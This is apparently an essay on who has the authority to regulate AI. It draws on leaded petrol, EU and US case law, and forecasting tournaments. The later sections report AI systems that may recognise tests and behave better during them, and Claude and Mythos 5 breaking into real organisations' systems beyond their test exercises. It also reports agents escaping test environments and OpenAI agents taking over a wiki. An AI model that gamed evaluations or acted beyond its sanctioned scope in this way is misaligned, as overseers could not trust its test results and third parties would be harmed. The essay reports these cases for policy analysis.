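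Firms can also capture officials to prevent a rule. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how Associated Octel, a British maker of lead additives for petrol, cultivated officials in New Zealand's energy ministry in the 1980s while it fought to keep its market there. Investors have similar motives today. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that a16z's founders help fund campaigns against state AI laws. McCune's own remedy is to include people who have built companies in every body that regulates new technology, which would give the industry seats on its regulator.

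Capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who writes a rule and who gains from it, but not by itself a reason to have no rule. Congress was able to abolish the airline board's control over routes and fares in 1978 because it had given the board its powers. Nobody outside a company has the same power over rules the company makes for itself.

### The claim that the public is frightened

Opponents of regulation often say that fear has distorted other people's judgment. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* begins, "Artificial intelligence will not destroy us. But fear-driven regulation might." ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* attributes the hundreds of AI bills in American states less to evidence of harm than to "anxiety and headline-fueled fears". Danco (2025), in *Builders, Solvers and Cynics*, another a16z essay, asks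 which "psychological drives" lie behind hostility to technology. McCune puts more of the blame on advocacy groups, which he says use fear as their main tool.

These writers claim to understand the issue better than the public does, just as a regulator would. They may be right, and they are free to try to persuade Congress. Their claim has to serve as a justification only when the public wants a rule and somebody refuses it on the grounds that the public is too frightened to judge.

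An investor's claim to know better faces the same tests as a safety agency's and does no better on them. Estlund's question of why expertise should give someone authority over others applies to an investor as much as to a scientist, and so does Dahl's doubt that technical experts are better judges of which risks to accept. By Viehoff's standard, outsiders would need some way to tell that the investor's judgment is reliable, but they can see that he will make more money if they believe him, which gives them a reason to doubt it.

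Hayek's argument avoids this problem because it depends on everyone's ignorance, including the developer's. Defenders of the freedom view would do better to rely on it than to attribute their opponents' views to fear, since frightened people may still be right.

### Leaded petrol

In 1925 the American makers of leaded petrol also warned against deciding out of fear. General Motors had discovered four years earlier that the additive tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that at least 13 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic soon after production began. The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference of industrialists, doctors and trade unionists.

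Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes the dispute over leaded petrol. Public health experts feared that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the population, but they had little evidence. Frank Howard, an industry spokesman, said that nobody was justified in reaching a conclusion "on fears at all". Robert Kehoe, a young doctor hired by General Motors, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. A hospital doctor proposed the opposite default, that the makers should keep it off the market until someone had shown that it was not poisonous.

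Kehoe's default prevailed in 1926, when an expert committee found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. The committee warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to let the industry pay for that research.

Over the following decades, industry provided nearly all the money for studying lead, and most of it went to Kehoe. He ran a laboratory the industry had built for him and was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. His main finding was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He based this partly on workers who did not handle the additive but breathed the air of a factory that made it. When critics objected, he tested Mexican villagers, who turned out to be eating from dishes that contained lead. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee, "I have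 more experience in this field than anyone else alive."

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was measuring the age of the Earth when he found more lead in his samples than theory predicted. He built an extremely clean laboratory and measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Kehoe had shown that lead was typical and concluded that it was natural. According to Needleman, representatives of Ethyl tried to buy Patterson's support with research money. After he turned them down, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts.

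The US government issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted it, recall warnings that it would endanger as many as 50 refineries (*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, 2009). One small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. Technology also helped to phase out leaded petrol, since lead ruins the catalytic converters that new American cars had to have from 1975. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high blood lead fell by 98%. According to Needleman, it took sixty years to remove lead from petrol after only two to introduce it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that Algeria, the last of them, stopped in July 2021. It also cites an estimate that the worldwide ban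 prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

The leaded petrol case shows that people's knowledge is unreliable when they have an interest in the answer. Kehoe probably did have the unrivalled experience he claimed, and he may have believed his results. The case also weakens Thierer's argument that society learns from its mistakes by experimenting. Americans ran an enormous experiment with leaded petrol and learned little from it for forty years, because the seller was paying for the measurements. The price of petrol did not help either, because it covered the cost of the additive but not the damage to children's brains.

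Industry objections to regulation can have merit, as the dispute over leaded gasoline shows. When the Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead in gasoline in 1972, it relied on a link between lead in the air and lead in people's blood. The industry attacked the evidence, and the agency conceded that the data were limited and gave more weight to the lead that children swallow in dust and dirt. The industry also warned that refiners might replace lead with chemicals that cause cancer. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a recent scientific review, still calls it important to keep benzene, one such chemical, from taking lead's place.

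Government experts also handled leaded petrol poorly. The Public Health Service left the research to Kehoe, and Bridbord and Hanson met resistance from public health scientists as well as from companies. People also remember leaded petrol because it went badly. In 1976, some biologists in Cambridge feared just as sincerely that recombinant DNA would cause epidemics, but those epidemics did not follow.

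### The chain of legitimacy

Even a company with perfectly reliable judgment about AI might lack the right to make rules for other people. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, compare the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal rules for "responsible AI". The two sets of principles are vague and hard to tell apart, and Microsoft's might have more influence. But Erman and Furendal think only the AI Act has a "chain of legitimacy", much like the connection between voters and officials that German constitutional law requires. People can trace a public rule back through delegation and elections to their own votes, which they cannot do with a rule that Microsoft's managers wrote.

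A politician's approval does not necessarily make a decision accountable to voters. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Although voters can hold the president responsible for signing the commitment, they have no way to hold anyone responsible for a careless audit.

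The chain does not reach everyone a public rule affects. If companies everywhere adopt European standards to keep their products uniform, a user in Brazil will live under those rules even though he had no more say in them than in Microsoft's.

Defenders of the freedom view reply that Microsoft doesn't govern anyone, because customers who dislike its rules can leave. This is partly right, since a voter who dislikes the AI Act must obey it until parliament changes it, while a customer who cancels a subscription escapes the company's rules at once. But customers need a rival to switch to, and their employers may have chosen the software for them.

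Being able to stop using a product does not help people who were never customers. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that AI companies had not yet released the models that attacked the company Hugging Face and several government websites in the summer of 2026, so no customer could have protested by giving them up. Nriagu similarly argues that smokers choose to smoke and mainly endanger themselves, whereas hardly anyone chooses to breathe the exhaust fumes from leaded petrol.

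Bystanders can sometimes sue, which is why Thierer relies so heavily on the courts. A lawsuit may work well enough for Hugging Face, which knows what happened and who was responsible, but it would have done little for a child living beside a busy road in 1970. Even if her parents had sold their car, she would still have breathed lead from other cars, and no court could have worked out whose petrol had harmed her.

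## The case for dividing the decision between experts and elected bodies

Somebody has to make rules on behalf of bystanders whom neither the market nor the courts protect. On one popular view, scientists should estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a body that answers to voters should decide whether the risk is acceptable. For example, security researchers might find that one attack in 5,000 gets past a model's safeguards, and ministers would then decide whether hospitals must accept that risk.

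People who hold this view think the other camps are each partly right. Ministers who ignore the evidence are like the jury in Brennan's example that ignored the trial. But measuring a danger does not give researchers a special right to decide how much of it other people must bear, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons.

Many regulators already work this way. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council advised federal agencies to distinguish risk assessment (estimating a danger) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). The European Union later gave the two jobs to different bodies. The European Food Safety Authority, founded in 2002, assesses risks in food, and the European Commission and national governments decide what farmers and shops may sell. Also in 2002, a European court defended this split in a case about animal feed.

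### Pfizer Animal Health v Council

Farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors can also give to people. Danish veterinary scientists warned that bacteria in livestock could become resistant to these drugs and pass the resistance on to bacteria in humans. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, even though the scientists admitted that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins.

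According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark". The committee thought a full assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passes from animals to people. A few days later Denmark submitted a study of live rats with new evidence that resistance could pass to people, but the committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. In December the Council, made up of national ministers, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed across the Union. It described the ban as an interim precaution that it could reconsider after more research.

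Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban, complaining that the Council had departed from its own scientists' conclusions. It also argued that Danish doctors were treating the infections successfully, that newer antibiotics would work if resistance spread, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court rejected these arguments on 11 September 2002. It held that the Council did not have to wait until people fell ill, because resistance is practically irreversible. The Council could also choose to keep as many antibiotics as possible effective, and protecting patients with weak immune systems was a legitimate aim.

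The court said that the committee's members had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities, and that "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." It considered the Commission's power legitimate because the European Parliament could control it politically. This reasoning is close to Estlund's complaint about experts who think they are bosses, although the judges were interpreting the EU's treaties, not settling a philosophical question.

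### What the judgment allows and forbids

Under *Pfizer*, political authorities may act before the science is complete, disagree with their advisers and decide how much risk society should accept. But they must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from independent experts who work openly. They may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. If they set aside a scientific opinion, they must give specific reasons whose scientific level is "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion.

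Suppose the EU's advisers report that a new model poses no immediate danger because no criminal has used it yet. The Commission could still restrict the model if testers had got it to break into a copy of a hospital network and the Commission explained why that result mattered more than the absence of real attacks. A commissioner's general unease about AI would not be enough.

It is less clear how *Pfizer* would apply to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Much of the case for that risk concerns systems that nobody has built, and a developer's lawyers would surely call it conjecture. The Commission could point to agents that have already escaped from test environments, but *Pfizer* doesn't establish how much evidence about today's systems would justify a rule about much more capable ones.

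The court also applied its test rather leniently. It held that the committee's dismissal of the rat study didn't count as a scientific opinion, since it contained no reasons. The analysis by the officials' own committee didn't count either, because it was neither independent nor public. But the court excused the missing opinion because the institutions already knew enough to judge the study themselves. In a companion case that Alpharma brought over the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, the court upheld the ban even though the Commission had not obtained the scientific committee's opinion on that drug.

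Paskalev (2012) argues in *Taking Reasoning Seriously* that this kind of review is stricter than it looks. Judges can check whether a conclusion follows from its stated premises even if they can't judge the quality of a rat study. Once officials have published their reasoning, new evidence can also undermine it. For example, the European Food Safety Authority cleared a genetically modified potato because it was very unlikely to pass on resistance to certain antibiotics and because those antibiotics were not important in medicine. When the World Health Organization then listed the antibiotics as very important, the authority kept its conclusion and argued that either reason was enough by itself. That damaged its credibility, and five member states went to court. The court annulled the potato's authorisation in 2013, though on procedural grounds.

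### Reasons and statutes in American law

American courts impose a similar duty on federal agencies. In 1977 the highway safety agency ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the agency repealed the rule before it took effect. It explained that carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, and that the highway safety agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

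Justice William Rehnquist agreed about the airbags but added, in a partial dissent, that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. Someone who would divide decisions between experts and politicians can agree with both the Court and Rehnquist. A president may prefer cheaper cars to safer ones, but his officials must say so openly instead of relying on a bad argument about seatbelts.

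*State Farm* protects the public against careless deregulation and firms against careless rules. It protects less against a government that never acts, because the Court required a fuller explanation when an agency repeals a rule than when it declines to make one. A government that leaves AI alone may therefore make few decisions that a court could review.

Congress can also exempt officials from the duty to explain their decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the ordinary provisions on judicial review of agency decisions, which are the basis for *State Farm*. The Commerce Department could therefore send Anthropic an order without the explanation another agency would have needed. Secrecy makes some sense when officials are keeping missile parts from a hostile state, but it is much harder to defend when an order deprives Americans of a commercial product.

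In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Herring fishermen had objected to paying for the observers a federal agency wanted on their boats, because the statute did not clearly say they had to. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may learn from the agency's view and must respect any discretion Congress has given it. The ruling did not end deference to agencies' findings of fact.

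The decision makes it harder for officials to stretch an old statute to cover a new technology. People who think Congress never meant export controls to work as a licensing system for AI should welcome that. However, Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that judges would end up answering scientific questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. If Congress banned AI models that pose an "unreasonable" risk without making clear who decides what is unreasonable, a federal judge who is neither an expert nor elected might decide.

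### Who can dismiss the experts

For most of the last century, Congress also tried to shield some expert agencies from politics. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to do so, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection.

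Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must be removable by him, because only then are they accountable to the president, "and the President to the people" (quoted by Ballotpedia). Erman and Furendal find the same kind of chain of accountability in the AI Act but not in Microsoft's rules. The dissenters answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal.

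According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception because the Court upheld job protection for its governors the same day it decided *Slaughter*, citing the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case.

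*Slaughter* makes the people who give orders answer more directly to an elected president, which supports the divided view's case for elected control, but it also threatens the independence of the experts. If the president can dismiss the head of an AI agency for publishing an inconvenient estimate, the agency's estimates may start to match his policies. Kehoe's research on lead suited the people who paid him, and a political employer could influence research in the same way.

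One solution might be to separate the two jobs completely. The Court left room for protecting officials from dismissal if they exercise no executive power, which it described as carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties". A board of scientists that tested AI models and published the results, but gave no orders, might therefore be able to keep its independence. If a laboratory refused to hand over a model, an official the president can dismiss would have to compel it. Jeffrey's panel, whose findings would suspend a model automatically, would almost certainly fail the Court's test.

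The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also limit a president's influence by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for any action. If a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party, but it would also let two commissioners block an urgent recall.

### How far AI rules follow the model

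The EU comes closest to the arrangement in *Pfizer*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do, and a company can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

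In the United States, a few senators tried to draft something comparable. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also have pre-empted some state laws.

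The negotiators disagreed about who should estimate the risks. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the negotiators had not published a text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by late September. Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

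A law like this would be much better than the Fable order, because Congress would have authorised the power for this purpose and a judge could ask for reasons. The court's role would still depend on the statute's wording. If the statute gave the commerce secretary discretion to decide which risks are unacceptable, a court would review her reasoning much as the European court reviewed the Council's. If it only banned "catastrophic" risks, then after *Loper Bright* judges might decide for themselves how many deaths count as catastrophic.

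Another gap in the draft, as Rozen describes it, is that a company could go to court if the government blocked its model, but there is no mention of a hospital being able to sue if the government let a dangerous model through. Officials who expect lawsuits only from companies have a reason to favor them.

### Value judgements inside the estimates

The most common objection to dividing the decision is that facts can't be separated from values. The American committee that recommended the distinction in 1983 accepted part of this. It listed dozens of questions that the evidence can't settle and that an assessor has to answer by choosing an assumption, such as whether harmless tumours in rats should count as a sign of cancer risk in people.

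AI testers face similar choices. Suppose they try 300 times to get a model to help design a weapon, and it refuses every time. If the attempts are independent and typical of what an attacker would do, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model would help in fewer than 1% of attempts, or with 99% confidence that it would help in fewer than about 1.5%. Their choice of figure should depend partly on how much worse a false reassurance is than a false alarm, which is a value judgement.

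If the testers publish both figures, ministers can choose the confidence level, but the testers will still have decided which weapons to ask about, how skilled an attacker to imitate and when to stop trying. Moss, in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen's point that people can perceive threats to a whole system only through models, and that ways of modelling "are not neutral".

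Technical thresholds can conceal the same kind of choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They admit that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might accept all their facts and still choose a higher limit.

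The divided view survives this objection, but its requirements change. Scher and colleagues state their value judgement openly, so a legislature could accept or replace it. Estimators should always state such judgements openly, and elected bodies should settle the most important choices before testing starts, including which errors they most want to avoid. Testers will still make many small choices, because no parliament can debate every experiment.

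### Political choices that delegation hides

Politicians may also give decisions to experts to avoid making them. Moss's list of the usual arguments for independent regulators includes the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's observation that they can shift responsibility away from politicians. A minister who fears both a cyberattack and the anger of the AI industry could ask a safety institute whether a model is "safe enough" and then claim to have followed the science. The institute would have made the political decision for him, and voters would not know whom to blame.

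In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) argues that EU officials turned ethical questions into technical ones while writing the AI Act, and that industry groups had far more influence than the people AI systems harm. His example is Franciska Manuputty, a Dutch single mother whom the tax authority wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm. The authority ordered her to repay €30,000, and she came to rely on food banks. Statisticians could have estimated how often the system led to false accusations, but they had no special authority to decide how many a country should tolerate.

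The charge seems too strong for the AI Act as a whole, since the elected European Parliament passed it by a large majority. It is stronger against the detailed rules under the Act. The Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the voluntary code of practice that most large developers have signed, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets them. The Commission may object, but the company chooses first. In *Pfizer*, the court reserved the choice of how much risk is acceptable for public authorities and would not let even independent scientists make it.

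Giving every decision back to politicians would not always be an improvement either. Moss points out that media regulators are meant to be independent partly to protect free speech. A minister who could decide which of a chatbot's answers are too harmful to publish might suppress those that criticise him. An elected body could reduce this danger by setting general limits in advance and leaving particular cases to people it cannot easily dismiss. *Slaughter* has made this arrangement more difficult in the United States.

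### Two conditions for superintelligence

A statement launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, combines scientific and public judgement in another way. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who disagree on most political issues.

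Stuart Russell, another signatory, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and only requires adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the scientific condition, but the condition about public support would keep superintelligence illegal if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist thought it safe. People might reasonably refuse because they expect to lose their jobs or their influence over society, and computer scientists have no expertise that would entitle them to overrule that refusal.

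Requiring approval from both scientists and the public gives each group a veto. Suppose each group judges correctly 80% of the time whether a system should go ahead, and their mistakes are independent. Scientists deciding alone would approve 20% of the systems that should not go ahead, while requiring both approvals would reduce that to 4%. But it would also reduce the share of good systems approved from 80% to 64%. The gain would be smaller if the public mostly copied the scientists, because the two groups would then make the same mistakes.

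The double condition therefore favours whatever arrangement is already in place. The signatories attach it to lifting a ban, so a minority of scientists could keep the ban in place after most people wanted it to end. If a government attached the same conditions to imposing a ban, a few scientists paid by the industry might prevent one. Neither condition has a clear threshold. Somebody would have to decide whether 70% of scientists make a consensus, which disciplines count, and whether the public includes people outside the country that builds the system.

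An elected legislature could reasonably enact the double condition, provided it could also repeal it. Scientists would then have a veto because voters' representatives had given it to them, not simply because they know more. An international agreement would be harder to undo. Scher and colleagues, who wrote their proposal to put the ban into practice, would at first give control to an executive council of the United States and China, though they concede that governments currently lack the political will for it. Such a council might stop a dangerous race. But if the agreement covered every country, as they intend, more than six billion people outside those two would live under rules made by governments they did not choose.

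### Moss's deliberative answer

Moss, a media scholar at the University of Leeds, thinks that dividing decisions between experts and politicians leaves out the public. Under a "technocratic" arrangement, experts settle questions as if there were objective answers, while under a "decisionist" one, politicians settle them on behalf of a passive public. He argues that regulators of digital technology are especially likely to lose touch with the public because they have to move fast, adapt their rules and cooperate closely with the firms they regulate.

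He would keep independent regulators but give people a "right to justification", an idea he takes from the philosopher Rainer Forst. Anyone affected by a decision could demand reasons for it, question them and help shape them. Besides publishing test results online, an AI regulator would have to explain in ordinary language why it accepted one risk and not another, and say whose interests lost out. It could ask a citizens' jury to examine a proposed rule, or to question its officials about a decision they had already made.

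Moss argues that people who disagree with a decision are more likely to accept it if they have heard the reasons for it, most other people support it, nobody could reasonably reject it on moral grounds, and they can reopen it later. He admits that the effect on public acceptance needs more research. Skitka's findings suggest that the effect may be weak among people with strong moral convictions about AI.

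Moss's proposal nonetheless fills an important gap in *Pfizer*. A statement of reasons that satisfies a court may be too technical for anyone else to follow, and a nurse might want to ask about things that Pfizer's lawyers had no interest in raising. Like Lafont, though, he is cautious about letting citizens' panels make the decisions themselves.

### Abiri's proposals

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is mainly concerned with perceived legitimacy, and with the power of AI systems and the firms behind them. His starting point is that a system can work well and still provoke resistance, because people want to know who made its rules and how to challenge them. He recommends three principles:

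- Integration: people should make the rules for AI in places that a society already accepts as having authority, such as legislatures and public agencies.
- Familiarity: the rules and the reasons for them should be in plain language and a stable format, so that people can learn what to expect.
- Contestation: anyone whom a decision affects should be able to get a prompt and impartial review that can change the result.

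Abiri's boldest suggestion is "public constitutional AI". Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri would have public institutions adopt such a document, with published reasons and regular opportunities to amend it. Engineers would turn it into instructions for the model, and auditors would check the model's behaviour against it. Citizens would have a say in the values, and experts would still do the technical work. Turning values into instructions would be difficult, however. A parliament might agree that a model should be "respectful of life" and leave engineers to decide whether it may discuss abortion or assisted suicide.

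Abiri also warns that legal forms can increase acceptance of power without making it more rightful. He cites research in which Chinese respondents regarded policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate if officials had followed legal procedures. The effect was smaller than that of treating people fairly, but it shows why public acceptance can't prove a regulator's right to rule. He therefore distinguishes "thin" legality, such as published and consistent rules, from "thick" legality, under which a political community writes the rules, hears the reasons and can contest them.

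He argues that resistance to AI governance can be a sign that authorisation, reasons or a means of appeal are missing, and that officials should not simply put it down to ignorance. This is good advice for regulators, because an agency that assumes its critics are confused has little reason to look for its own mistakes. But resistance can have other causes. Associated Octel fought to keep lead in New Zealand's petrol because it sold lead, and a better appeals process would have given it another way to oppose the lead's removal.

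## Whether anyone understands the harms of AI well enough to overrule others

An agency that attributes resistance to ignorance should know more than the people who resist. But there are at least four kinds of knowledge about AI's harms: how a system works, what harm it has done, what harm it may do, and how bad that harm would be.

People who know more than others about one question concerning AI's harms often talk as if they knew more about all of them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. The developer knows most about how it trained the model, but the hospital has the records of who waited too long. The next version will also dispatch ambulances, and nobody has records of that yet, so somebody has to forecast its effects. The developer's engineers also have no special training in deciding whether a hundred people should wait an extra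 hour so that one person lives.

### How a system works

Developers have the clearest advantage in understanding AI's harms. They hold the training data, can examine unfinished versions of a model, and can read the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. But their advantage is smaller than an aircraft maker's. Engineers design each part of a wing for a purpose, whereas training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers why a model acts as it does. Developers therefore learn what a model will do mostly by testing it.

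Tests become less informative if the model recognises them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced models, raised this worry in March when it reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is, and its developer won't know by how much.

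### What harm it has already done

Developers also hold most of the records of what their models have done, but they do not always find the harm in them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

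No outsider could have run that search, but the missing case came to light because an outsider was about to look. Government testers found another problem themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute put Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with the model's safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

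Firms may also keep quiet about what they find. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

Some harm never appears in a developer's records. If a patient stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, his doctor may find out even if the company doesn't. A labour economist is better able than an AI laboratory to say how many translators have lost work. Franciska Manuputty knew that she had not committed benefit fraud long before the Dutch tax authority admitted it.

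### What it may do in future

People who claim the right to overrule others usually rely on a forecast, and the best-known attempt to compare forecasters on AI took place before ChatGPT existed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its two groups of participants: specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", who had predicted short-term events unusually well.

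*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting contest with 169 participants. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap hardly narrowed over four months of discussion.

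The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One side may well have been right, but neither could do much to persuade well-informed, well-motivated opponents, so a third person should be slow to defer to either.

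Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the average probabilities they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test of AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
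| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is not enough reason to trust the specialists over the superforecasters, because specialists in climate technology made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which makes their forecasts better when it does. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

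Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is evidence that such knowledge is unevenly spread, as the argument for epistocracy requires. However, individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, so a government that wants a prediction should probably ask many people instead of the most eminent one.

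The forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Waiting for more results will not do much to show whose estimate of extinction risk is right, because survival would barely favour either group's estimate and nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance that humanity reaches 2100, and the specialists' implies 97%. If humanity does reach 2100, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters' by less than 51 to 49.

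The institute now runs a larger panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions every month over three years. The early results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) show that experts expect AI to have large effects on society by 2040, but disagree widely about how large and how soon. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after a critic showed that it had presented a question about what the panel would later say as a question about what would happen. The institute asked about AI's effect by 2040 a second time in the wave described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The same people also answer questions that events will settle within months, so the panel can build up the track records that most people with strong opinions about AI lack.

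Knowing today's models well does not remove the uncertainty about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly do what their developers intend, but was still very worried about future models.

### How bad it would be

Dahl doubted that technical experts have any advantage here. People who would suffer a harm usually know best what it would be like for them, though they may know little about how likely it is.

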